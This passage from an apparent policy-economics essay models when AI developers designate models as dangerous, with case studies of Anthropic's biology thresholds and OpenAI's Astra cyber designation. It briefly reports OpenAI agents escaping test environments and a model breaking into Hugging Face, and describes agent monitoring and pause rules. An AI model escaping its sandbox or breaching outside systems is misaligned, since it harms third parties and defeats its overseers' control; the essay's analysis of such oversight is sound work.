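A self-interested developer will designate a capability that is only 1% likely if the safeguards are the cheapest, but will wait until it is 71% likely if they are the most expensive. A framework that requires more expensive safeguards at higher thresholds therefore makes such a developer slower to declare that it has reached them, even though the danger is greatest at those thresholds.

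Anthropic found the ASL-3 protections affordable but doubted that later ones would be. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called security against the most capable attackers' top-priority operations "currently not possible" and said it would probably need government help.

Removing the heavy consequences makes it easier for a developer to declare a capability honestly, but the declaration then prevents less harm. GovAI's commentators, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, worry that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They note that the old policy already let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections, and they had doubted that the company would ever pause.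 On balance, they prefer that Anthropic state honestly what it will do rather than make a promise it would break.

### Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and went only to vetted partners. Anthropic tested the model against its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and the higher CB-2 for new ones.

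Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes the lower threshold. The company treated the model covered by the card as having passed it, as it had many earlier models, and would have needed compelling evidence to decide otherwise.

The higher threshold was harder to assess. The strongest evidence that the model met it came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist outperformed all three teams with one. Graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI.

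However, the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. Its plans were overly optimistic, and it sometimes continued with a plan after identifying a flaw in it. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to develop scenarios for a biological catastrophe, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic couldn't check in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work.

It concluded that the model fell short of CB-2 but was near the border, and said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

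Doubt led to a designation at the lower threshold but not at the higher one, partly because Anthropic's definition of CB-2 requires the model to supply the missing expertise for the whole process, from designing a weapon to using it. One weak step can keep a model below the threshold. No company could ethically run the full process as a test, so some steps will always be in doubt.

Anthropic still added protections against the higher risk. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and had an older model answer them. But it left its security controls at ASL-3. It thought a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's unprotected biological abilities, perhaps by stealing the weights, although it didn't believe states were making this a priority.

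Both choices make sense if each safeguard has its own cutoff. Blocking biology questions costs the developer little and can start at once, so even a self-interested company will do it when the probability of a dangerous capability is fairly low. Security against theft by a state costs far more, so the company's cutoff for it is higher. The formal verdict doesn't reflect the decision to block questions, and that decision alone would lead a reader to overestimate how cautious the company was about theft.

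The new safeguards affected biologists much more than other users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards together triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. An August update cut blocked biology requests by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, but the company acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers still couldn't use the model for their research.

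Anthropic said the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while it improved the classifiers. A delay would have cost the company sales, while the blocks mostly burdened one group of users. The company therefore chose a response with a smaller *a*, which makes a developer more willing to designate. The choice may also have been better for everyone, since other customers got the model sooner and biologists still got answers from the older one. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so this case doesn't distinguish between them.

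(A US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend access to both models three days after launch. Any sales it lost as a result say little about the cost of the safeguards.)

Anthropic reached the same two verdicts on the next versions, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, and applied the same biological safeguards. It again made its judgement on the higher threshold "with some uncertainty".

### Astra

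OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the most informative case because the precautions were expensive and OpenAI paid for many of them itself. It is also the hardest to interpret because OpenAI was dealing with a serious security failure at the same time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Other OpenAI models break into Hugging Face during a test |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and pauses some work on it |
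| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some training and says its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |

OpenAI tested Astra in the few days before its August announcement, reached its conclusion one evening and published it the next day. It paused every internal activity involving Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training, and arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test the model.

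By September the evidence was much stronger. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

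Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. It built a browser attack that ran commands on the user's computer when the browser opened a file, and an operating system attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. After these results, the possibility that Astra had reached the Critical threshold was no longer remote, but the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI still had to judge how far the results would extend to others.

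#### What the precautions cost

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says that its 20% figure for the extra computing needed for monitoring applies only to the *inference* computing being monitored, meaning the computing used to run models, and that the amount varies a lot between kinds of work. If the monitored work made up a quarter of a company's computing, monitoring would add about 5% to the total. Some reports made the figure sound larger than it was. The Next Web, for example, called it "a fifth of the machine". An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company wouldn't pass the costs of monitoring directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

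The delays may have cost more. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many Astra jobs were still on hold in mid-August, and some small experiments were still on hold in September. After the release, OpenAI began monitoring all outside use of Astra that involves tools, which it said took significant computing power. It hasn't said how much any of this cost in dollars.

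The precautions also limited what users could do. Advanced cybersecurity work was at first open only to a small group of testers. Axios reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistakenly interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task that a company runs through its own software stops.

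Only some of this resulted from the designation. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face break-in, and some of the monitoring also covers models it never designated as Critical. The doubt about Astra accounts for the extra controls on that model and part of the delay to its release.

OpenAI also adopted a small cutoff rule within the monitoring system. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing one job for a while does little harm and is easy to undo, so it makes sense to do it even at a low probability of a real breach.

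#### How people read the decision

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considered the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, thought the effort was genuine and argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, keeping those researchers partly offset the company's losses from the delay. Freedman added that how long such efforts last will depend partly on market pressure.

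Constantin (2026) was less impressed, noting in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in the preceding three weeks, although the company had deliberately lowered its safeguards for those tests. The Next Web later reported that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

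That looks like a missed capability, whatever label the model had. It doesn't follow that the cutoff was too high, because a developer with a cutoff of 2% will still leave a dangerous model unprotected if it wrongly thinks the probability of danger is 1%. But the episode shows that OpenAI's caution about Astra in August wasn't typical of its decisions a month earlier.

The break-in probably changed the company's incentives too. A second incident would have been easy to trace to OpenAI and much harder to excuse, so OpenAI would have borne a larger share of any further harm. A purely self-interested company would have become more careful for that reason alone. It would also have had reason to think its models were more capable than its tests had suggested.

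### Do these decisions show low cutoffs?

In all of these cases a developer added safeguards before it was sure they were needed. That rules out a cutoff close to 100%, but the predicted cutoff was never that high. A developer with a cutoff of 33% would also designate some models that probably lack the capability. If it acted on a probability of 35%, it could truthfully announce that it had taken precautions without definitive evidence.

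The table above shows that if safeguards are cheap enough, even a developer that ignores everyone else's losses will designate at 1%. Anthropic's description of ASL-3 as affordable suggests that Opus 4 may have been such a case. A company would also want some of the ASL-3 controls anyway, because weight security protects its most valuable property. So even if Anthropic was weighing the harm to strangers, the Opus 4 decision is weak evidence of it.

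Developers can also influence how much protection a designation requires. Anthropic's safeguards report acknowledges that its ASL-3 standard, robustness against "persistent attempts to misuse" a model, has several reasonable interpretations. The company chose one that requires significant obstacles on the most likely routes to harm. It rejected stricter ones, partly because their burdens might be out of proportion to their benefits. This is a sensible way to design safeguards, but the same report says that nobody can yet estimate the expected damage with confidence, so the company was weighing those burdens against a benefit it couldn't state. A developer that decides both whether a model is dangerous and how much protection this requires can declare models dangerous more readily, because it can limit the protection that follows.

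#### The missing cases

The public record is also a biased sample. Suppose a developer with a cutoff of 33% tests 20 models whose probabilities of having a dangerous capability are spread evenly between 0% and 50%. It designates about seven of them, and it can announce all seven as precautionary decisions because the capability is more likely absent than present in each. Someone who hears only about those seven would think the developer very cautious, but it also cleared the other 13, about 12 of which should have been designated under a social cutoff of 2%.

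Developers have published some of their decisions to clear a model. Anthropic explained why Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't need ASL-3, and OpenAI disclosed that o3 was below its High threshold in biology. Anthropic also concluded that its threshold for automated research didn't apply to Mythos 5, because the model was not close to replacing its senior researchers and hadn't produced a lasting doubling in the pace of progress. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reached a consistent conclusion. These clearances are useful evidence, but they don't include probabilities, so they can't give a numerical lower bound on a developer's cutoff. The CB-2 verdict is the most useful, because Anthropic said that the model was near the border and still didn't designate it.

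The cases that never became public could matter more. A company might decide against running a test, settle a doubtful result privately, or use a risky model internally without releasing it. Anthropic and OpenAI are also only two of the dozen companies that GovAI counts as having frontier safety frameworks. They may be more careful than the rest, or just more open about it.

Companies also assess themselves. GovAI's commentators say Anthropic is in effect "grading its own homework", because it judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. Outside experts took part in most of these evaluations, and some of their findings were unwelcome, such as how well the non-specialist biology teams performed. But the companies chose the experts and made the final decisions.

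Still, some of the facts are hard to explain on the sceptical reading. Anthropic could have kept quiet about how close Mythos 5 came to the higher threshold. OpenAI could have waited three and a half weeks for the September evidence before restricting Astra, and during that time it would have avoided costs that fell largely on itself. A company with a high cutoff and no concern for outsiders would have been tempted to wait, though the break-in had weakened that temptation.

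Astra is therefore the best evidence of a fairly low cutoff, at least for a company that has just had a public failure. The earlier biology cases fit a low cutoff equally well, but they also fit what a self-interested developer would do if safeguards were cheap. A developer could make such cases far more informative by recording, before each decision, how likely it thinks the model is to have the capability, and later publishing these probabilities for every model it tested, including those it cleared.

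## What ratio of harm to loss do developers' thresholds imply?

Even when a developer doesn't publish a probability, we can use its decisions to infer bounds on how it weighs a missed capability against an over-designation. Economists call this kind of inference *revealed preference*. For example, a driver who pays a $5 toll to save ten minutes must value her time at no less than $30 an hour. According to Koessler and colleagues, some safety regulators have used the same idea to set limits based on the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving.

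### From a decision to a ratio

Applying this to designation only requires rearranging the rule for the private cutoff, so that a self-interested developer designates when

*bH*/(*aL*) > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

The left-hand side is how many times worse a missed capability is for the developer than an over-designation. In the running example, this ratio is 2 for the developer and 50 for everyone combined. A developer's ratio must be at least (1 − *p*)/*p* if it designates at probability *p*, and at most that if it declines to.

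| Probability at the time of the decision | Designating implies a ratio of at least, and declining at most |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 33% | 2 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.11 |

We can therefore learn very little about the ratio of harm to loss from late designations. OpenAI may have been 90% sure when it announced in September that it believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Designating at 90% shows only that a company considers a missed capability at least a ninth as bad as an over-designation, which nobody doubted. We can learn more from the restrictions OpenAI imposed in August, when it was much less certain.

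Two decisions can narrow the range. If a developer designates a model as dangerous at a 10% probability and clears a similar model at 5%, its ratio of harm to loss is between 9 and 19. If it designates at 5% and clears at 10%, no single ratio fits both decisions, so either the harm or the loss differed between the two models or the developer was inconsistent.

Outsiders seldom know *p*, which weakens both bounds. If a company designates a model when the probability could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, outsiders can conclude only that its ratio is at least 4, the figure for 20%. If it clears a model in the same range, they can conclude only that its ratio is at most 19, the figure for 5%. The relevant *p* is also the developer's own estimate. If a company designates a model because it privately thinks a capability is 30% likely, outsiders who think it is 5% likely will infer a ratio of at least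 19, when the decision implies only a ratio of at least 2.3.

### What the frameworks promise

Raman and colleagues point out that capability thresholds can reflect how much risk a company tolerates without stating it. This is a reason to compare the frameworks' wording, although none of the standards below includes a probability that the capability is present.

OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Its automated tests have pass marks, and a model that exceeds one *may* have reached the threshold. The company wants tests with high precision (most flags are correct) and high recall (the tests flag most of the capable models). It doesn't say how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss, which is the number a ratio of harm to loss would give. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that the framework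 isn't much of a commitment because it is so vague about the level of assurance.

OpenAI comes closest to stating a cutoff in its separate Frontier Governance Framework. It says there that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. This describes past practice, and OpenAI doesn't promise to do the same every time.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the test was whether a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The current policy uses "plausible" for sabotage, "determines" for automated research, and "significantly help" for known weapons, meaning help to people with basic training. Anthropic thinks every frontier developer whose model crosses a threshold should make a "strong argument" that the model won't lead to catastrophe. For sabotage, this argument can be fairly simple while the risk is only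 plausible, but must become more thorough as the risk gets harder to rule out. Anthropic admits that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment.

Other companies mostly describe how much a model helps an attacker. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* compares their wording on cyberattacks. Google's level requires "sufficient uplift" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Uplift means the extra help an attacker gets from the model. Amazon refers to "material uplift" and Microsoft to "meaningful uplift". None of these phrases indicates how sure the company has to be. Google DeepMind also runs early-warning tests, which should raise an alert before a model reaches one of its critical levels.

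Magic, a startup that builds AI for programming, sets its threshold at a model that would give a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. But this is the chance that the attack succeeds, and Magic could be anywhere from 5% to 95% sure that its model gives the student that chance.

#### Turning the words into numbers

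Some professions define words like these as probability ranges. American intelligence analysts use "likely" for probabilities of about 55% to 80%, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it for anything from 66% up. British intelligence analysts use "realistic possibility" for roughly 40% to 50%. AI developers have no such scale, so the ranges in the next table are assumptions. Another assumption is that each phrase marks the lowest probability at which the developer would take the action.

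| Wording | Action | Assumed cutoff | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: "unable to rule out" | Treat the threshold as crossed | 1–20% | 4–99 |
| OpenAI: "appears likely" to cross | Start work on safeguards | 50–80% | 0.25–1 |
| Anthropic (2025): not "sufficiently far away" | Apply ASL-3 protections | 1–10% | 9–99 |
| Anthropic (current): sabotage is "plausible" | Assess the risk in public reports | 5–40% | 1.5–19 |
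| Anthropic (current): "determines" that the research threshold is met | Adopt stronger security and monitoring | 50–95% | 0.05–1 |
| Anthropic's advice to the industry: a "strong argument" for safety | Hold back until someone can make it | 1–10% chance that the safeguards are inadequate | 9–99 |
| Google DeepMind: early-warning alert | Assess the model more closely | 10–50% | 1–9 |
| Amazon and Microsoft: "material" or "meaningful" uplift | Add safeguards | Any | None |

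In the "strong argument" row, unlike the others, the developer already accepts that the model is dangerous and has to decide whether the protections on it are good enough. The ratio therefore compares the harm from relying on inadequate protections with the loss from holding back a model whose protections were adequate.

The second row's "likely" suggests a higher probability than the first row, even though starting work on safeguards is less burdensome than a full designation and so should happen at a lower one. But a promise to act when something is likely doesn't stop a company from acting sooner, and OpenAI had begun strengthening its biology safeguards as its models approached the High threshold. Promises of this kind therefore give only a weak minimum for the ratio. The same is true of "determines", since Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause even in cases where its policy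 doesn't require one.

Only a decision not to designate a capability as dangerous can set a maximum for the ratio. The best public example is Anthropic's verdict that Mythos 5 fell just short of the company's higher biological threshold. If that meant a 20% to 50% probability that the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic's ratio for that threshold was at most 4. But the company might also have been fairly confident that the model fell short by a small margin, in which case the verdict would set a much looser limit on the ratio.

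"Unable to rule out" is the most cautious standard OpenAI has described. The ratios assumed for it are all above 2, the ratio that pure self-interest would produce in the running example, but only the upper half of the range reaches society's ratio of 50. This would be good evidence that OpenAI cares about strangers if the example's figures applied to OpenAI, but nobody outside the company knows whether they do.

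### Many explanations for one ratio

The observed ratio combines four quantities, and outsiders usually know none of them. Each developer in the following table has a ratio of about 9 and would therefore designate at any probability above 10%. Each row differs from the running example only as described.

| What is different | Cutoff that would be best for everyone |
|---|---|
| The developer bears 9% of the harm instead of 2% | 2.0% |
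| The developer counts a dollar of other people's losses as 8 cents of its own | 2.0% |
| The harm from a missed capability is $225 billion instead of $50 billion | 0.4% |
| An over-designation costs $222 million instead of $1 billion | 0.4% |
| The developer counts everyone's losses in full, and the harm is only $9 billion | 10% |

The developer in the last row has exactly the best cutoff, while those in the third and fourth rows wait until the probability is more than 20 times the best cutoff. A low ratio can therefore mean either that a company expects little harm or that it expects a lot of harm to other people. Critics need to know the size of the harm before inferring indifference from a high cutoff, as do companies before inferring public spirit from a low one.

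The wording of capability thresholds also mixes severity with probability. Suppose testers are certain that a model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1% to 3%. Whether this is "significant" help depends on how the company defines "significant", so we can't infer its cutoff if it says no. Google's phrase "expected harm" already includes the chance that harm occurs.

Anthropic's research threshold is harder still to interpret. It can be met if AI progress doubles in speed and it is "plausible" that automation was a substantial cause. If "plausible" means a probability of at least 20%, Anthropic could be certain that this condition was met while thinking that automation probably wasn't a substantial cause. Using that certainty as *p* would give a ratio near zero, although acting on a 20% chance implies a ratio of at least 4.

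The loss from designating also depends on the safeguards that follow. For a Critical model, OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for halting development until the company has worked out what safeguards would be good enough, so a ratio inferred from a High designation is little help in predicting when OpenAI would make a Critical one. OpenAI's advisory group also tries to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Less disruptive measures reduce *L*, which can make the company appear more worried about the harm even when nothing else has changed.

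The ratio also depends on what competitors do. OpenAI's advisory group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose, and the company may relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. Safeguards on one model prevent less harm if criminals can use another, so *H* falls. This could explain why Anthropic recommends stricter standards for the whole industry than it commits to alone. If every developer adopted them, each one's safeguards would prevent more harm and drive away fewer customers, so the same company could sincerely apply a high ratio to joint action and a low one to acting alone.

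Companies write these documents for different readers. OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework for regulators and uses the Preparedness Framework for practices that may go further than the law requires. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, which gives the company a reason to promise less than it intends to do. A company that mainly wants to reassure the public has a reason to promise more. A company's decisions are therefore better evidence than its wording, especially when it gives something up by making them.

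### Industries that publish their limits

Aviation and nuclear power have numerical risk limits, but a number alone isn't enough to infer a ratio of harm to loss. The American aviation limit, for example, is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours.

Suppose a crash costs $2 billion, mostly for 190 deaths at $10 million each. A risk of one in a billion per hour then has an expected cost of about $2 an hour. An hour of an airliner's flight is worth far more than that to its passengers, so nobody would ground a plane to avoid such a risk. The limit makes more sense as a standard for designers. If a type of aircraft will fly 50 million hours in total, cutting the failure rate from two in a billion to one in a billion prevents 0.05 crashes on average. That saves $100 million, which could easily cover the price of a backup part. The implied ratio depends on the price of the precaution,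 which the limit doesn't include but an aircraft manufacturer can look up.

British nuclear regulation comes closer to stating a ratio. Above its upper limit, a risk is unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce, so the implied ratio has no maximum. Between the upper and lower limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, as Koessler and colleagues explain. If this means spending up to ten times the value of the harm prevented, operators must act as if the harm were ten times larger. The same rule would lower the social cutoff in the running example from 2% to 0.2%. "Grossly disproportionate" is a vague standard, and critics say the principle can encourage excessive caution and hold back innovation.

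These industries are much stricter than the running example. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. The running example's catastrophe kills 100,000 people, and a 2% cutoff lets through a model with a 0.2% chance of causing it. That is 2,000 times the loosest of those limits, for a disaster 100 times as large. To keep the chance to one in a million, the developer would have to designate at a probability of just 0.001%, which implies a ratio of about 100,000. (The industrial limits apply per year and the cutoff applies per model, but this doesn't come close to closing the gap.)

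It doesn't follow that 100,000 is the right ratio for AI, because few regulators appear to have weighed costs against benefits systematically. Most seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Their limits vary enormously. British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat a one-in-a-million yearly chance of 1,000 deaths as acceptable, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels treat even a one-in-a-billion chance as unacceptable.

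The maritime industry has tried to derive its limit from a ratio of benefit to risk. Regulators calculated aviation's economic benefit per expected death, using airlines' revenue to measure benefit, and applied the result to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work well for AI, since a company's revenue may leave out benefits such as scientific advances. Using revenue alone would make *L* too small and the ratio of harm to loss too high.

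Engineers can't test a one-in-a-billion failure rate directly either, so they calculate it from the known failure rates of parts. AI developers have nothing equivalent. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that it is hard to make structured safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, and attributes this to the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability.

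### Attempts to put probabilities on AI thresholds

Most of the numbers in developers' frameworks describe the capability or the harm. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Magic's threshold includes a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new software flaws, and Meta's covers flaws that would take human experts a month or more to find. OpenAI's 2023 framework suggested that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people doing important cyber operations, but OpenAI later removed that figure. Such numbers help define the threshold, but they don't set how sure a company must be that a model has crossed it.

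The white paper itself proposes a Bayesian network, which would supply probabilities. For an email scam, the network might link the quality of an AI-written message to the chance that a victim responds, and that chance to the money lost. Each new test result changes the probabilities throughout the network.

Where data are scarce, the developer can enter an expert's opinion into the network as a small imaginary dataset. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30% chance that a message from the model will be expert quality, and is confident enough for the opinion to count as 10 observations. If testers then find that 20 of 40 messages are expert quality, the combined estimate is 23 out of 50, or 46%. After 4,000 messages, the expert's opinion would hardly matter. For rare catastrophes there may never be that much data, so the estimate would still depend on which experts the developer asked.

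Such a network could estimate both *p* and much of *H*, because it traces the path from the model's capabilities to the resulting damage. But it can't determine how much risk is too much, and the white paper doesn't propose a definitive threshold. Raman and colleagues recommend leaving a margin of safety for errors in the estimates and accepting "good, not perfect" thresholds. A margin would make the ratio harder to infer, since outsiders would need to know whether a developer had applied it to the probability, the harm or the final cutoff. A company that doubled its estimate at each of those three steps would end up eight times as cautious as it intended.

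### What a developer would have to disclose

Outsiders can infer how much of the harm a developer counts if they have its stated cutoff, a harm model and an estimate of what the safeguards cost. If a developer designates any model with at least a 10% probability of having the capability, it weighs a missed capability 9 times as heavily as an over-designation. If an over-designation would cost the company $500 million, it gives a missed capability a weight of $4.5 billion. If the total harm under its harm model is $50 billion, it must be counting each dollar of harm as 9 cents. Those 9 cents could come from its own exposure, from concern for other people or from both.

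The developer would also have to estimate what an over-designation costs its users and everyone else. If the total were $1 billion, anyone could calculate that the social cutoff is 2% and that the developer's is five times as high. People who disagreed with the $50 billion figure could substitute their own.

Developers already have some of this information. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what might change that conclusion. Anthropic has to explain in its Risk Reports whether its models' benefits justify their risks, and it has described these reports as quantifying risk. Information about costs is scarcer. For example, The Next Web reported a 20% overhead for monitoring, but we can't convert that into dollars without knowing the cost of the monitored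 computing.

Publishing a detailed harm model could help attackers by describing the most promising routes to disaster. A developer could publish the totals and show the individual steps only to outside reviewers. The developer could also choose its estimates to justify a cutoff it already wanted. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting limits in advance makes it harder to decide afterwards that a risk is acceptable, but the developer would still have an incentive to produce low estimates. Reviewers would need to check the probabilities as well as the cutoff, preferably against the developer's earlier estimates for models whose abilities have since become clear.

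## Why would a national cutoff differ from a global one?

The 2% cutoff in the running example is based on losses worldwide, but no government is accountable to the whole world. A government that counts only the losses inside its borders is in much the same position as a developer that counts only its own, so the same formula applies. The odds for the national cutoff are the odds for the global cutoff multiplied by *a*/*b*, where *a* is now the country's share of the loss from an over-designation and *b* is its share of the harm from a missed capability.

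Suppose the country that hosts the developer would bear 80% of the loss and 25% of the harm. Its cutoff would then be odds of 3.2 to 50, or about 6%. A country with no developer might bear 5% of the harm but only 1% of the loss, because its people would just wait longer for the model. Its cutoff would be about 0.4%, which is stricter than the global cutoff.

| Decision maker | Loss share (*a*) | Harm share (*b*) | Cutoff |
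|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 50% | 2% | 33% |
| Host country, including the developer | 80% | 25% | 6.0% |
| Whole world | 100% | 100% | 2.0% |
| Country with no developer | 1% | 5% | 0.4% |

A national cutoff can therefore be too high or too low for the world as a whole. At a 4% probability of danger, the host expects to lose $0.77 billion by designating the model and $0.5 billion by not designating it, so it clears the model, which leaves the world about $1 billion worse off than a designation would. At 1%, the country with no developer would want a designation because it would cost that country about $10 million and save it $25 million, but the designation would cost the world about $0.5 billion more than it saved.

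A host government's cutoff would still be much better than the developer's. If models' probabilities were spread evenly, moving the cutoff from 33% to 6% would remove about 98% of the extra loss that the developer's cutoff causes. This assumes the government weighs its own citizens' losses correctly and doesn't adopt the developer's view of them.

The country with no developer rarely gets to decide. It can ban the model at home, but most of the danger would still come from abroad. Suppose a ban would cost its users $10 million and prevent only 2% of the $2.5 billion of harm that the country faces if the capability is present. The ban is then worthwhile only if the probability that the capability is present exceeds 20%. A government could therefore sincerely want the host country to designate a model as dangerous, even though it would allow its own citizens to use that model.

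### How the harm and the money are spread

Pathogens and malicious software cross borders easily. The hackers behind NotPetya targeted Ukraine, but the malware also crippled the American drug company Merck and the Danish shipping company Maersk, which put its losses at up to $300 million. An AI model can also cause harm abroad because foreign criminals can use it over the internet, steal its weights, or download them if the developer has released them.

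The share of the harm that falls on the host country depends on the kind of disaster. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output but has only about 4% of its people. A harm share of 25% might suit an attack on the payments system, whose damage roughly follows economic activity. If an epidemic killed people everywhere at the same rate, and every death were valued equally, the American share would be 4%. A host country with 4% of the harm and 80% of the loss would have a cutoff of 29%, nearly as high as the developer's.

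Valuing foreign lives less than American ones would raise the global cutoff but leave the national one unchanged. If the 5,000 expected deaths in the running example were spread evenly over the world, about 200 of them would be American, worth $2 billion at $10 million each. If an analyst valued each foreign death at $1.25 million, the total harm would fall from $50 billion to $8 billion, which would raise the American share to 25%. The global cutoff would rise to 11%, but the national cutoff would stay at 29% because the American harm would still be $2 billion.

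The gains from AI are much more concentrated than the harms. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. Profits, wages and tax revenue go disproportionately to the countries where the developers are based. Customers abroad benefit too, so the host country bears only part of the loss when a capability is wrongly declared dangerous. If half of that loss fell on foreigners, the host's cutoff would be 3.8% instead of 6%.

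Strategic competition has the opposite effect and raises a national cutoff. A government may value a lead over a rival for its own sake and count any delay as a loss of security. Much of that loss is a transfer to the rival, like lost market share, so it isn't part of the world's *L*. If the host in the running example thought a delay would cost it $2 billion of strategic advantage, its cutoff would rise from 6% to about 21%. Some of the advantage may be good for the world, for instance if the rival would be more reckless with the technology, but each government is likely to believe that its own lead benefits the world.

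### Domestic and global costs of carbon

American officials have argued for years about whether to count harm to foreigners in climate policy. The *social cost of carbon* is the damage in dollars from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, and agencies use it to decide whether a rule that cuts emissions is worth its cost. By 2017 they had used it in more than 80 regulations with benefits of about $1 trillion, according to *US Climate Policy in a Global Context* (Greenstone, 2023). Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere, so a ton emitted in Texas does the same damage as a ton emitted in India, and most of that damage falls outside the United States.

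| Administration | Damage per ton emitted in 2020 | Whose damage counts | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | About $50 | Everyone's | 3% |
| Trump, first term | $1–$7 | Americans' | 3% and 7% |
| Biden, interim (2021) | $51 | Everyone's | 3% |
| Biden, final (2023) | $190 | Everyone's | 2% |
| Trump, second term | No official figure | Americans', where the law requires any estimate | None set |

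These swings came from changes in the discount rate, which reduces the weight of future damage, and in whether damage abroad was counted, as The Conversation's *What is the social cost of carbon?* explains. GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors, isolates the effect of counting damage abroad by using the same models and the same 3% discount rate. Counting only domestic damage lowered the estimate from $50 to $7. S&P Global (2021) puts the bottom of the first Trump administration's range at $1. *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists the later figure of $190, which would have been $120 at a discount rate of 2.5%.

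The fall from $50 to $7 implies that Americans bear 14% of the damage. If they also bore 14% of the harm from a dangerous AI capability and 80% of the loss from an over-designation, the American cutoff would be about 10%. That figure only illustrates the size of the effect, because nobody has shown that AI harm would be spread like climate damage.

#### The case for domestic figures

Supporters of a domestic social cost of carbon argue that a government's first duty is to the citizens who elect it and pay for its rules. According to ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Metric*, Circular A-4, the American regulatory guidance from 2003, also tells agencies to focus on domestic costs and benefits, and the Obama administration departed from it because carbon has global effects. Resources' *The Strategic Costs of Carbon Emissions* describes the legal case for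 a domestic figure as sound, and reports the worry that a global figure makes Americans spend too much on benefits that go to others. In 2022, a federal judge in Louisiana sided with several Republican state attorneys general who had sued over Biden's interim figure, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold.

The current policy goes further than using a domestic figure. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark (2025) tells agencies that they will need to put a dollar value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. Where a statute requires them to consider emissions, they should do the minimum and look only at domestic effects unless the law demands more. Clark, who then ran the White House office that reviews regulations, justified leaving the estimates out by citing their uncertainty.

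#### The case for global figures

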